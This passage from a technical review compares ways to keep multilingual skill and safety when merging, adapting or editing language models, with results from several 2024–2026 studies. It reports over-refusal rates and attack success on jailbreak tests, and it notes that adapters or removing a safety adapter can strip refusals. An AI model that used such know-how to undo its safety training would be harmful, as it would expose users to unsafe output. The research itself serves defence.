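When a model barely knows a language, the expert needs much more training before merging. In *BYOL* (Bring Your Own Language), Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) built experts for Māori and Chichewa, a language of Malawi. For Chichewa, they continued pretraining Gemma 3 on about 433 million tokens, split equally among English text, Chichewa text and text translated into Chichewa. They then ran SFT in Chichewa and English and merged the expert with Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3.

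Their merge is the chat-vector formula with $a = 1-\lambda$ and $b = \lambda$, which makes it a linear average of the chat model and the expert.

With the 4-billion-parameter model, raising the expert's weight $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.7 lifted the average Chichewa score from 36.91 to 51.73. The score fell at higher weights, so the best merge did better in Chichewa than the expert alone. The English score peaked at 66.38 with a weight of 0.3 and then gradually declined. The average of the two languages was highest (58.08) at 0.6, the weight the team chose. The expert had also become worse in many other languages, and merging restored performance in nearly all of them on a multilingual exam.

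The safety results are more mixed. The table shows the Chichewa models' scores on three English tests. BBQ tests for social bias, and ToxiGen tests how well a model recognises toxic statements. Higher scores are better on both. RealToxicityPrompts counts toxic continuations, so lower scores are better.

| Test | Gemma 3 4B | 4B expert | 4B merged | Gemma 3 12B | 12B expert | 12B merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
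| BBQ | 59.34 | 48.66 | 54.25 | 67.43 | 54.37 | 70.62 |
| ToxiGen | 81.49 | 42.45 | 77.55 | 86.17 | 60.64 | 86.49 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.35 | 4.79 | 1.44 | 0.21 | 4.26 | 0.85 |

Zamir and colleagues say that the merged models closely match the original. The merged 12B model does on the first two tests, but at both sizes the merged model produced about four times as much toxic text as the original. None of the three tests measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, and none is in Chichewa. The team warns that merging alone is unlikely to guarantee safety in many languages.

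### Choosing the weight

Instead of maximising an average, a developer can set a minimum skill score $f_l$ and a maximum attack success rate $c_l$ for each language $l$ before looking at the curve. The developer then picks the weight that gives the new language its highest score $S_{\text{new}}$ within those limits:

$$\lambda^{*} = \arg\max_{\lambda} S_{\text{new}}(\lambda) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S_l(\lambda) \ge f_l \ \text{ and } \ A_l(\lambda) \le c_l \ \text{ for every } l$$

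where $S_l$ is skill and $A_l$ is attack success. Suppose tests of five merges gave these invented scores:

| Expert's weight | Chichewa skill | English skill | Swahili skill | English attack success | Chichewa attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 66 | 50 | 2% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 43 | 67 | 50 | 3% | 11% |
| 0.4 | 48 | 66 | 49 | 4% | 9% |
| 0.6 | 51 | 65 | 46 | 6% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 51 | 62 | 41 | 10% | 19% |

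The average of the Chichewa and English scores is highest at a weight of 0.6. But if the developer requires scores of at least 65 in English and 48 in Swahili, and allows attack success of at most 5% in English and 10% in Chichewa, only a weight of 0.4 qualifies. At 0.6, the Swahili score is too low and attack success exceeds the limit in both English and Chichewa.

Each floor should be below the starting score by at least the test's margin of error, or noise alone could rule out a good merge. Zamir and colleagues seem to have chosen 0.6 using the same benchmarks they report, which may slightly inflate the merged model's scores. The gain of about 14 points in Chichewa is too large for that to explain.

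If no weight meets every limit, the developer can vary $a$ and $b$ separately. With a single weight, increasing the language change weakens the alignment change. At a weight of 0.6, the merge keeps only 40% of the change that turned the pretrained Gemma into an aligned model. Setting $a$ to 1 and $b$ to 0.5 would keep all of the alignment change and half of the language change.

### Safety and skill in four languages

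Shin and Hwang (2026) tested refusals directly in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B and trained an expert model for each of Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu on 70,000 to 80,000 instructions, and a safety expert on 2,000 English examples. They then merged the safety expert with one language expert at a time.

Their method decides automatically which expert supplies each layer. For each layer $\ell$, it divides the size of an expert's weight change by the size of the original weights, then expresses the result as a share of that expert's total:

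$$r_\ell = \frac{\lVert \theta_\ell - \theta_{0,\ell} \rVert}{\lVert \theta_{0,\ell} \rVert}, \qquad p_\ell = \frac{r_\ell}{\sum_k r_k}$$

If a layer's share is 0.035 for the safety expert and 0.030 for the language expert, the gap exceeds the 0.001 threshold, so the merged model uses the safety expert's layer. If the shares are 0.0314 and 0.0310, it uses the average of the two layers. A finer version makes this choice separately for each layer's attention and feed-forward modules.

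The table gives the results for Llama. The four language columns show the percentage of unsafe replies on MultiJail, according to the judge model Qwen3Guard. The other columns show average accuracy on MMMLU (without Telugu), the reading test Belebele and MGSM. Task arithmetic adds the two experts' task vectors.

| Model | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu | MMMLU | Belebele | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
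| Before training | 36.1 | 36.6 | 14.7 | 42.8 | 37.3 | 55.1 | 51.5 |
| Language expert | 54.8 | 36.9 | 17.8 | 41.8 | 35.3 | 56.3 | 48.8 |
| English safety expert | 12.4 | 16.6 | 10.3 | 24.9 | 34.6 | 54.2 | 48.7 |
| SFT on both datasets | 35.9 | 22.2 | 12.7 | 33.3 | 35.2 | 55.5 | 46.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 20.6 | 26.4 | 13.0 | 31.8 | 35.7 | 55.7 | 50.0 |
| TIES | 41.0 | 19.7 | 11.4 | 25.4 | 35.1 | 55.6 | 46.3 |
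| DARE | 30.5 | 26.4 | 13.0 | 28.6 | 36.0 | 56.1 | 49.2 |
| Fixed layer swap | 21.7 | 23.2 | 14.9 | 25.2 | 35.4 | 56.3 | 49.6 |
| Automatic swap, layers | 11.8 | 24.8 | 13.6 | 24.5 | 36.0 | 56.2 | 50.2 |
| Automatic swap, modules | 15.6 | 22.3 | 13.1 | 26.4 | 36.2 | 55.8 | 50.7 |

The swaps were safer on average than the standard merges, with 18.7% to 21.2% of replies unsafe compared with 23.0% to 24.6%. The swaps also kept slightly more maths skill than most of the standard merges. SFT on both datasets was less safe, averaging 26.0% unsafe replies. But if that run used all the data, safety examples made up only about 3% of the mix, and a larger share might have made the model as safe as the swaps.

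The safety expert was even safer, at 16.0%, without any merging. Its skill scores were within 2.1 points of the language experts' averages, because language training had brought little measurable gain. The paper reports a starting Belebele average of 50.1, which would make the gain look larger, but the four scores behind it average 55.1. Judging by these tests, a developer could skip the merge and train the original model on the English safety examples. A language expert may write better Korean or Telugu than the original, which would justify a merge, but the study didn't test open-ended writing. It also didn't test over-refusal.

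Shin and Hwang report that their layer-wise method beat fixed swapping in 14 of 20 comparisons. Four of the 20 are averages of the others, and without them it won 11 of 16. A better choice of fixed layers might also have narrowed the lead. In Bengali, taking six low and four high layers from the language expert, instead of eight and four, cut unsafe replies from 23.2% to 17.8%, lower than with either automatic method. Average skill fell by only 0.4 points.

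### Where the safety did not transfer

On Qwen3, the best result was in Korean. Language training raised the rate of unsafe replies from 11.0% to 40.1%, and the layer-wise swap reduced it to 6.8% with almost no change on MMMLU. In Swahili, no form of training or merging lowered the rate, which was 27.2% before training and between 27.9% and 31.8% afterward.

Even before merging, 31.4% of the English safety expert's replies in Swahili were unsafe, so merging it could add little protection in that language. Developers should therefore test the safety expert in the target language before merging. If it fails, it needs safety examples in that language.

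The size of the Swahili problem is uncertain because the two automated judges disagreed. The second judge, based on Gemma 3, rated 72.9% of Qwen3's original Swahili replies unsafe, over 45 points more than Qwen3Guard did. Human annotators, who read Korean translations of 50 replies per language, agreed with Qwen3Guard on 70% of the Swahili replies and with the Gemma judge on 64%. For Korean replies, the agreement rates were 100% and 88%. Some of the disputed Swahili replies may have been gibberish, which Qin and colleagues often found in Qwen3's Swahili.

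### Conditions for a merge

As in other merges, the models must share an architecture and a pretrained ancestor, but they can come from different developers. Huang and colleagues added vectors from two chat models that other developers built from Llama 2 to their Chinese model. The resulting models scored 6.85 and 7.28, close to the 7.03 with the vector from Meta's chat model.

The tokenizers should match too. Developers often add tokens for a new language, which gives the two models' input and output tables different sizes. For Breeze, a Chinese model based on Mistral 7B, Huang and colleagues left those tables out of the sum and halved the vector. The merged model scored 7.77, compared with 7.34 for Breeze's own instruction-tuned version.

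The models must also have stayed close enough to their common starting point, but nobody has established a general limit. Yu and colleagues found that DARE stopped working on the larger changes from continued pretraining, but the chat vector and BYOL merges worked despite such changes. A developer can check by testing an equal average of the two models. If the average does much worse than either model in a language both can handle, the two models have probably drifted too far apart.

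Merging during training is one way to limit drift. In Branch-and-Merge, a 2024 method by Alexandrov and colleagues, the developer trains several copies of the model on different parts of the data, merges them and continues training from the merged model. Each round changes the weights less than a single long run would.

### Adding more languages

Merging that works for one language may not work for ten. Zamir and colleagues left merging several languages to future work, and Shin and Hwang made a separate merged model for each language. Aakanksha and colleagues merged several languages, and their three-language merge outperformed their six-language one, though the choice of test languages may explain the difference.

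The arithmetic gives a reason to expect interference. Averaging six language vectors shrinks any change unique to one language to one-sixth of its size. Adding all six at full strength avoids that dilution but moves the model further from its aligned starting point. If the vectors are equally long and at right angles to one another, their sum is $\sqrt{6}$ (about 2.4) times as long as each one. Swapping layers has a similar limit, because only one expert can supply the lowest layers unless the developer averages several.

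A developer with several target languages could keep a separate merged model for each, which takes more storage and a way to direct each request to the right model. The developer could also train one expert on a group of related languages and merge it once. If the developer instead adds experts one at a time, every language needs retesting after each addition, because a new expert can reduce performance in an earlier language below the minimum acceptable level.

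## Adapters and updates confined to selected weights

Merging combines models after training. A developer can also decide before training which weights may change. Let $m_j$ be 1 if weight $j$ may change and 0 if it stays fixed. The earlier estimate of how a small training step affects the Thai loss then becomes

$$\Delta L_{\text{Thai}} \approx -\eta \sum_j m_j\, \frac{\partial L_{\text{Thai}}}{\partial \theta_j}\, \frac{\partial L_{\text{batch}}}{\partial \theta_j}$$

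A weight that stays fixed during alignment can't contribute to forgetting. The model can still lose skill in a language such as Thai if that skill depends on the weights that do change.

### Low-rank adapters

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a widely used adapter. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices beside it:

$$h = (W + BA)\,x, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}$$

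Here $x$ is the layer's input, $h$ its output, and $r$ the rank, which is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. The adapter has $r(d+k)$ weights. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, that is 16 × 8,192 = 131,072, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. After training, the developer can add $BA$ to $W$ permanently or keep it separate and switch it on when needed.

A small adapter can still cause a lot of forgetting, because $BA$ can change every entry of $W$ and applies to every input in every language. In *MoE-LPR*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen1.5-1.8B on 24 billion tokens of Greek, Hungarian and Turkish, plus a little text in the model's stronger languages. Full fine-tuning lowered the average score in English, Chinese and Spanish from 53.97 to 49.73. A rank-8 adapter lowered it to 44.43 without improving performance in the new languages. At rank 64, the adapter learned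 the new languages about as well as full fine-tuning did, but forgot even more.

Adapters look better in safety training, which uses far less data. *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training three models on multilingual refusals. Full fine-tuning changed maths and knowledge scores most, while LoRA caused smaller but noticeable losses.

### Separate adapters for language and task

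Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues (2020), in *MAD-X*, used one adapter for the language and another for the task. Each has the form

$$\text{output} = U\,\text{ReLU}(D\,h) + v$$

where $D$ compresses the layer's activity $h$ into fewer dimensions, ReLU sets negative values to zero, $U$ expands the result again, and $v$ is the signal that bypasses the adapter. To recognise names in Quechua using labelled examples only in English, a developer would:

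1. Train an English and a Quechua language adapter on unlabelled text, with the main model fixed.
2. Place a task adapter on top of the English adapter and train only the task adapter on the English examples.
3. Replace the English language adapter with the Quechua one and keep the task adapter.

MAD-X also uses an invertible adapter to adjust the token embeddings to each language, and the adapter's inverse does the same at the output. The main model was XLM-R. Across 16 languages, task adapters without language adapters averaged 29.8 on named entity recognition, below the 32.6 from ordinary fine-tuning, so MAD-X's advantage depended on the language adapters.

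Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AdaMergeX*, adapted the idea to generative models such as Llama 2 7B. They argue that nobody can train a pure task adapter, because every task comes in some language. They therefore define language ability as a difference between two adapters trained on the same reference task, usually next-token prediction on Wikipedia text. For maths in Thai, the calculation is

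$$A_{\text{Thai maths}} = A_{\text{English maths}} + t\,\big(A_{\text{Thai text}} - A_{\text{English text}}\big)$$

where $t$ sets the strength of the language change. The developer needs no Thai maths data. On five tasks in up to 12 languages, this method averaged 33.3, compared with 31.9 for a LoRA adapter trained only on the English task and 25.4 for an older method that simply adds adapters. Most of the benefit over the untuned model's 18.1 therefore came from English task training. With XLM-R, AdaMergeX beat MAD-X by 8.0 points on common-sense questions and 15.9 on reading comprehension.

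A developer could put English refusals in place of English maths in the same formula, but the AdaMergeX experiments did not include safety training.

### A frozen expert for the original languages

Like MoE-CT, MoE-LPR adds experts to a frozen model. In each layer, a small router scores six experts for each token (the frozen original and five trainable copies) and combines the outputs of the top two.

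The router first trains only on the new languages, so it may send English tokens to the wrong experts. A review stage then trains the router alone, on text in both old and new languages. Its English, Chinese and Spanish text came to 138 million tokens, or 0.6% of the 24 billion in the first stage. For each token $t$ in these languages, the loss includes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LPR}} = -\sum_t \log G_0(t)$$

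where $G_0$ is the router's score for the frozen expert. Minimising it steers the original languages back to the original weights. The table gives average scores on five tests.

| Model | Greek, Hungarian, Turkish | English, Chinese, Spanish | French, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.36 | 53.97 | 46.35 |
| Full fine-tuning | 41.12 | 49.73 | 42.46 |
| MoE-LPR without review | 45.04 | 47.14 | – |
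| MoE-LPR without the routing loss | 45.13 | 51.32 | 44.22 |
| MoE-LPR | 45.07 | 52.12 | 45.25 |

Freezing the original weights was not enough to prevent forgetting, since the model without review lost nearly 7 points in its original languages. Most of the recovery came from training the router on some text in those languages, and the routing loss added 0.8 points. French and Portuguese also benefited, though they were not in the review data. The finished model still lost almost 2 points in English, Chinese and Spanish, perhaps because every token also passes through a second expert that has learned only the new languages.

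The MAD-X, AdaMergeX and MoE-LPR experiments measured how well models learn tasks and languages. None directly tested whether language adapters reduce the loss of multilingual skill during alignment, so their value for that purpose remains an inference. A direct test would use the same safety data to train a model with full fine-tuning, with a single LoRA adapter, and with a LoRA adapter combined with language adapters. It would then compare skill in each language among checkpoints with similar attack success rates.

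### Soteria

Another approach is to search the existing model for the weights to change. In *Soteria*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) looked for these weights in attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. They translated five simple tasks, such as naming opposites and capital cities, into each of 12 languages. They recorded each head's average activity on prompts with correct worked examples. They then shuffled the example answers, inserted the recorded activity into that one head, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The heads with the largest effect matter most for that language.

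To find the direction of harm, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on harmful answers. The edit subtracts the resulting weight change, but only in the output weights of the selected heads:

$$\theta' = \theta - \lambda\, s \odot (\theta_{\text{harmful}} - \theta)$$

Here $s$ is 1 for the selected weights and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Updating half of all heads changes about 3% of the weights in an 8-billion-parameter model.

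One version uses a single set of heads that rank highly in at least 75% of the languages. With Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered average attack success on MultiJail from 41.6% to 19.0% in five high-resource languages, from 43.5% to 24.8% in Arabic, Thai, Bulgarian and Hindi, and from 38.7% to 23.3% in Tamil, Bengali and Telugu. But on XThreatBench, the team's own test, it made Phi-3.5-mini safer in English and less safe in five other languages, with attack success in Thai rising from 5% to 16%.

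The gains from separate edits for each language are harder to judge because the reported starting attack rates conflict. Banerjee and colleagues write that these rates often exceeded 60% in low-resource languages on MultiJail, but their table for the same four models lists none above 52%.

General skill barely changed. Llama's MMLU score fell from 73 to 72.9, and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, stayed at 44.14. Each test gives only one score per model, so a loss in Tamil could go undetected. The main experiments also did not measure over-refusal.

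### Sparse weight editing

Liang and colleagues calculate their edit without gradient training. They compare activity on harmful and harmless requests and select "safety neurons", the feed-forward units that respond most differently to the two. The edit $\Delta W$ changes only the weights feeding those neurons, and it minimises

$$\lVert X_h\,\Delta W - D \rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert X_b\,\Delta W \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \Delta W \rVert^2$$

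with a limit on the rank of $\Delta W$. The rows of $X_h$ are the layer's inputs for harmful requests in, say, Bengali, and those of $X_b$ are its inputs for harmless ones. $D$ is the gap between the neurons' activity on the Bengali requests and their activity on the English versions. The first term closes that gap, the second protects ordinary behaviour, and the third keeps the edit small.

Suppose one neuron has one input, the gap is 2, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is negligible. If the input is 1 for the harmful request and 0 for the harmless one, the best edit is 2, which closes the whole gap without affecting the harmless request. If the input is 1 for both, the best edit is 1, which closes half the gap and shifts the harmless request by just as much. The method works well only where the layer's inputs differ between the two kinds of request.

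The team tested 313 machine-translated harmful requests in each of eight languages. The language columns show the number of unsafe replies, and the last two show average accuracy in maths and general knowledge.

| Model and method | English | Chinese | Japanese | Bengali | Hebrew | MGSM | Multilingual MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, before | 6 | 9 | 79 | 110 | 39 | 32.8 | 37.1 |
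| Weight edit | 4 | 3 | 34 | 65 | 46 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| MPO | 4 | 8 | 50 | 91 | 36 | 33.7 | 36.9 |
| MPO and weight edit | 2 | 1 | 30 | 58 | 36 | 32.8 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 16 | 12 | 39 | 98 | 48 | 32.0 | 49.4 |
| Weight edit | 3 | 5 | 9 | 60 | 24 | 31.6 | 49.2 |
| MPO | 6 | 5 | 8 | 25 | 17 | 38.4 | 47.2 |
| MPO and weight edit | 0 | 0 | 2 | 11 | 11 | 38.7 | 47.7 |

The edit made both models safer in most languages with almost no loss of skill, and combining it with MPO usually worked best. But the edited Qwen2.5-7B still gave unsafe replies to 19% of the Bengali requests, and Hebrew did not improve on either Llama model tested. Some other models lost more skill, with Qwen2.5-3B dropping 2.3 points on multilingual MMLU and Qwen2.5-1.5B dropping 2.4 on MGSM. The main results don't include over-refusal, which the edit could increase because it is designed to move activity towards a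 pattern associated with refusing.

### Shared safety pathways

Miao and colleagues look for connections between safety neurons in neighbouring layers. They use each feed-forward neuron's activity and gradient to score its contribution to refusals, then discard neurons that also rank highly on ordinary requests. They treat two neurons as part of a pathway if both tend to be active together on harmful requests, or if resetting one to its usual level on harmless requests changes the other's activity.

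The method identifies pathways separately in English and nine other languages. The overlap with English is called the "shared" pathway. Training uses harmful English requests paired with safe answers, along with translations of both, and updates only the weights in the English pathway, which make up 0.46% to 0.71% of each model. The table shows average attack success on MultiJail over 12 languages. The random pathways had the same number of weights as the real ones.

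| Weights trained | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.93 | 31.91 | 28.11 |
| Random pathways | 9.61 | 8.96 | 26.94 |
| All weights | 8.70 | 8.89 | 24.48 |
| LoRA adapter | 2.54 | 5.94 | 24.90 |
| Safety pathways | 2.54 | 4.97 | 8.29 |

The team concludes that the location of the changed weights matters more than their number. The Gemma and Qwen3 results fit that view, but on Llama the random pathways achieved 85% of the reduction. The size of Qwen3's gain is uncertain because another table in the paper, which covers ten languages, lists its starting rate as 15.17%, with the same final rate of 8.29%.

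In a comparison on five languages, Llama's average attack success rate was 4.58% with this method, 5.27% with training on shared safety neurons and 6.22% with MPO. Its rate in Swahili fell from 37.78% to 5.71%. Safety also carried over to languages missing from the training data. When the team left out each of five languages in turn, Gemma's average attack success rate in the missing language fell from 10.10% to 3.87%.

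Llama's average MGSM score rose from 40.67% to 40.93% and its MMMLU score fell from 51.85% to 51.40%, while Qwen3 improved slightly on both. The comparison runs with full fine-tuning and LoRA used a learning rate 2.5 times as high and five passes through the data instead of three, so the lower learning rate and fewer passes could account for some of the retained skill.

This is the only one of the three weight-selection studies whose over-refusal results are described here. On XSTest, refusals of harmless requests fell from 0.8% to 0.4% for Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% for Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen3. The paper gives no breakdown by language.

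### Whether safety and language skill use separate weights

All three methods assume that a developer can change refusals without disturbing much else. That requires the selected weights to affect refusals strongly and to matter little for language skill.

The evidence for a strong effect on refusals is good. When Miao and colleagues replaced the activity of Qwen3's safety pathways with their average activity on harmless requests, attack success on another test, AdvBench-x, rose from 32.5% to 82.7%. Doing the same to random pathways gave 32.7%. Banerjee and colleagues found that subtracting the largest 3% of the harmful weight changes, wherever they occurred, reduced attack success less than editing the selected heads.

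Neither result shows that these weights affect only safety. The masking tests report only attack success, so a pathway that also helps the model read Korean would produce the same result. Soteria's heads certainly have other uses, since the team chose them for their role in ordinary tasks.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) argues against the idea that some directions in a model's weights affect safety alone. In its experiments, the directions with a strong effect amplified both useful and harmful behaviour. Harmful and useful prompts also activated overlapping regions inside the models.

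Liang and colleagues' own tests support this. When they removed the anchor that protects harmless behaviour from the edit to Llama-3.2-1B, the model stayed about as safe, but its MGSM score was 11.0% instead of 18.4%. Because the edit still changed only safety neurons, some of them evidently contribute to maths. Safety neurons also overlapped less between low-resource languages and English than among high-resource languages, so a single safety region for all languages is unlikely.

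Safety and skill seem to share many weights, so choosing which weights to change offers only partial protection. The direction of the change also matters, which would explain how Soteria can edit heads that handle ordinary tasks while barely changing MMLU scores. A developer should therefore combine a restricted update with an explicit constraint on harmless requests in every language that matters. Swapping whole layers between models relies on a coarser separation and needs the same tests.

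### Failures in use

A system with one adapter per language must choose the right one for each request, and a two-word Portuguese message might activate the Spanish adapter. Regional varieties cause problems even when the system identifies the language correctly. *Efficient Test Time Adapter Ensembling for Low-resource Language Varieties* (2021) describes language adapters as especially brittle on varieties with little available training text, and proposes ways to make existing adapters more robust without training new ones. Soteria's separate edits for each language also depend on identifying the language correctly, while its shared version applies the same edit to every request.

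Mixed-language prompts have no single correct adapter. If a user writes an English instruction around a harmful phrase in Swahili, the English adapter may handle the instruction well but fail to detect the harmful phrase. MoE-LPR's router chooses experts token by token, which might suit such prompts better, but the MoE-LPR tests don't cover them. A developer should test both harmful and harmless mixed-language requests with each adapter the system might select.

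Adapters can also undo safety training while the original weights stay intact. The model's behaviour depends on $W + BA$, so a harmless-looking adapter can cancel the changes that produce refusals. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' RESTA experiments, Llama 2 gave about twice as many harmful replies after adapter training as after full fine-tuning. If the protection is instead in a separate safety adapter, anyone who can load the model without that adapter can remove the protection. Adding the safety change to the main weights prevents accidental removal, but each new language adapter still needs a safety test with those weights.

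The memory and computation needed to serve these models vary widely. In a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and four 4,096 by 4,096 attention matrices in each, rank-16 adapters on those matrices contain 16.8 million weights. At two bytes per weight, that is about 34 MB per language, compared with about 14 GB for another copy of the model. Keeping adapters separate adds some computation to every token and makes it harder to process requests in different languages together. MoE-LPR needs more memory and computation because it raises the total from 1.8 billion weights to 5.8 billion, and the number active for each token to 2.6 billion. A single edit for all languages, as in sparse weight editing or the shared version of Soteria, leaves the model the same size and adds no computation.

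## Combining the methods in one training run

A released model usually combines several of these methods, so readers can't tell from its final scores which step helped. Developers also publish very different amounts of detail. Cohere's report on Tiny Aya covers the whole sequence of training steps, while Google DeepMind's report on Gemma 4 mostly describes the finished models.

### The order of steps in Tiny Aya

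*Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024) describes a dedicated safety step for Cohere's earlier Aya 101. A teacher model wrote refusals, and the team machine-translated them into 101 languages and trained Aya 101 on them. Human experts judged that harmful replies to adversarial prompts fell by 78–89%, but the general quality of the model's answers also fell.

Tiny Aya learned much of its safe behaviour from ordinary training answers instead. Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Aya*, describe four steps:

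1. **Pretraining:** The model trained on 6 trillion tokens. The last part of the run used the best text and added instruction-style data in all 70 languages.
2. **SFT:** One copy trained on data from every region. Three others specialised in South Asia, in Africa with Europe and West Asia, and in Asia-Pacific with Europe and West Asia.
3. **Preference training:** The all-region copy had a brief round, which taught it facts such as its own name and aimed to maintain its safety.
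4. **Merging:** The team merged the all-region model with each regional one.

For part of the SFT data, three large models each answered a prompt in the target language. Command A, a larger Cohere model from 2025, was instructed to write only safe and helpful text and combined the best parts into one answer. Salamanca and colleagues cite Aya Expanse, Cohere's 2024 multilingual model, as an earlier use of synthetic data to support many languages.

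The team tried linear, SLERP and TIES merges at several weights. They chose the merge with the best average score across a region's languages, while also looking for a high minimum score and checking that safety had not fallen. They merged after preference training. In experiments by Aakanksha and colleagues, this order produced a higher win rate but slightly more harmful replies.

### What the two reports disclose

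Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says the model's post-training was similar to Gemma 3's, with an added thinking mode. Salamanca and colleagues summarise Gemma 3's post-training as learning from a larger model's outputs, followed by reinforcement learning.

| | Tiny Aya | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Language shares | A chart of regional shares, with more detail in an appendix. English is the largest language in every mix | Not given |
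| Safety data | Safe answers in each language, written by Command A | Unsafe and toxic examples filtered out. Safety share not given |
| Preference training | Brief, and only for the all-region model | No separate account |
| Merging | Methods and selection rule described | None described |
| Skill by language | Reported for many tests | An average for text. Separate scores for speech |
| Safety by language | Lowest and mean rates, plus separate scores | Not given |

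The largest Gemma 4 model averages 88.4% on MMMLU, compared with 70.7% for Gemma 3 27B. The newer model's thinking mode may account for some of this large improvement, and the average could have risen even if scores in one language fell. Google DeepMind also reports better safety in every category with few unjustified refusals, but gives no figures for either claim.

### Which steps have evidence behind them

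Merging is the best-supported step in Tiny Aya. Salamanca and colleagues compared the regional models before and after merging and found that merging made all of them safer across languages, though not as safe as the all-region model. The table gives the share of safe replies in MultiJail's ten languages, and refusals of harmless English prompts on XSTest.

| Model | Safe replies, weakest language | Safe replies, mean | Over-refusal in English |
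|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya, all regions | 87.0% | 91.1% | 10.4% |
| Tiny Aya, Africa and West Asia | 77.5% | 87.8% | 10.4% |
| Tiny Aya, South Asia | 78.1% | 90.0% | 10.4% |
| Tiny Aya, Asia-Pacific and Europe | 82.9% | 89.7% | 10.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 79.9% | 88.7% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.6% | 85.8% | 4.0% |

Qwen3's mean looks respectable because its other nine languages average about 95%. In Swahili, 91% of its replies were invalid and 7% were unsafe.

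Command A shaped Tiny Aya's training answers and judged the MultiJail replies, so its judgements could favour Tiny Aya over the other models. XSTest covers only English, so the table can't show whether Tiny Aya's safety in Swahili or Thai came with more over-refusal.

Some evidence also supports regional specialisation. On FLORES-200, the regional models translated from English better than the all-region model, by 1.7 points on average for African languages and 5.5 for South Asian ones. A developer who mainly needs translation might accept a small loss of safety for this improvement, but it matters less for a general assistant.

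The evidence for keeping preference training short is weaker. Salamanca and colleagues say they kept it short to prevent catastrophic forgetting and make the model easier to adapt, but their main results don't compare it with a longer round. Those results also don't isolate the effect of rewriting translated prompts to sound more natural. Both steps are reasonable, but a good final model doesn't show that either was necessary.

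The balance between languages in the finished Tiny Aya model is also open to dispute. The model averaged 39.2% on maths in African languages, far above Gemma 3 4B's 17.6%, but scored lower than Gemma overall across the 35 languages tested. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares Tiny Aya with other models of up to 9 billion parameters and finds it strongly skewed towards the languages with the most resources. That comparison includes much larger models and languages Tiny Aya wasn't designed to support, so it doesn't directly contradict Cohere's results.

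### Outside tests of Apertus and Gemma 4

Apertus was pretrained on text in more than 1,000 languages, with about 40% of the text not in English. Neuwinger and colleagues tested two finished versions of the 8-billion-parameter model, Apertus 8B and its successor, version 1.5. From the first to the second, attack success on translated HarmBench prompts fell from 10.1% to 1.9%, and the English MMLU score rose from 61.6 to 70.2. But over-refusal rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, and attacks wrapped in known jailbreak prompts still succeeded 24.6% of the time. The newer version is more cautious, but we can't tell from these scores which training step made it so.

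For Gemma 4 31B, the difference between English and other languages depended on the prompts. Attack success was 6.5% in English and 4.2% in translation on HarmBench, but 0.8% and 3.2% on a second set. Over-refusal was low, at 3.2% and 7.5%. Gemma 4 31B had also helped write and translate the test prompts, which may have affected its scores.

### Comparing the remedies

Developers cannot confidently copy the recipe behind any of these models. It makes more sense to start from the observed damage and try the remedy that needs the fewest resources among those that could plausibly repair it.

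| Remedy | Data needed | Training cost | Serving cost | Chief failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average with an earlier checkpoint | Test prompts only | None | None | Loses some of the safety gained |
| DPO on the model's own answers | Prompts in each language and a reliable judge | Low to moderate | None | Copies the judge's mistakes |
| Harmless counterexamples | Checked requests and answers in the affected language | Low if added to a planned run | None | Wrong labels teach unsafe answers |
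| New language shares | Good instructions in the weak languages | A new SFT run | None | Repeats a small dataset until the model memorises it |
| English pivot during training | Matching prompts in English and other languages | Moderate | None | Spreads English mistakes and refusal habits |
| Reasoning in English | Questions in each language with English reasoning | Moderate to high | More tokens if the model would otherwise answer directly | Some users can't check the reasoning |
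| Replay | Clean text, or text from the starting model | About 5% extra for a 5% share | None | Poor or unsafe text teaches the wrong behaviour |
| Merging specialist models | Data for each specialist | One run per specialist | None for a single merged model | Weakens refusals, or skill in one language |
| LoRA adapter | The same as for the intended training | Less memory than full fine-tuning | None if added to the weights, small if separate | Can still cause forgetting or undo safety |
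| Editing selected weights | Harmful and harmless requests in each language | Usually low | None | Changes weights that also support useful skills |

The costs exclude testing each candidate in every language.

### An invented case: three symptoms in eight languages

Suppose a developer has an 8-billion-parameter model for English, Spanish, German, Korean, Hindi, Arabic, Thai and Swahili. The figures in this example are invented. The developer tests each language with 1,000 knowledge questions, 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. The table shows percentages before and after safety SFT.

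| Language | Knowledge | Replies in the right language | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70 → 69 | 100 → 100 | 6 → 1 | 5 → 7 |
| Arabic | 57 → 56 | 99 → 98 | 14 → 2 | 5 → 27 |
| Thai | 56 → 44 | 99 → 68 | 18 → 3 | 4 → 7 |
| Swahili | 44 → 32 | 97 → 96 | 30 → 6 | 3 → 6 |

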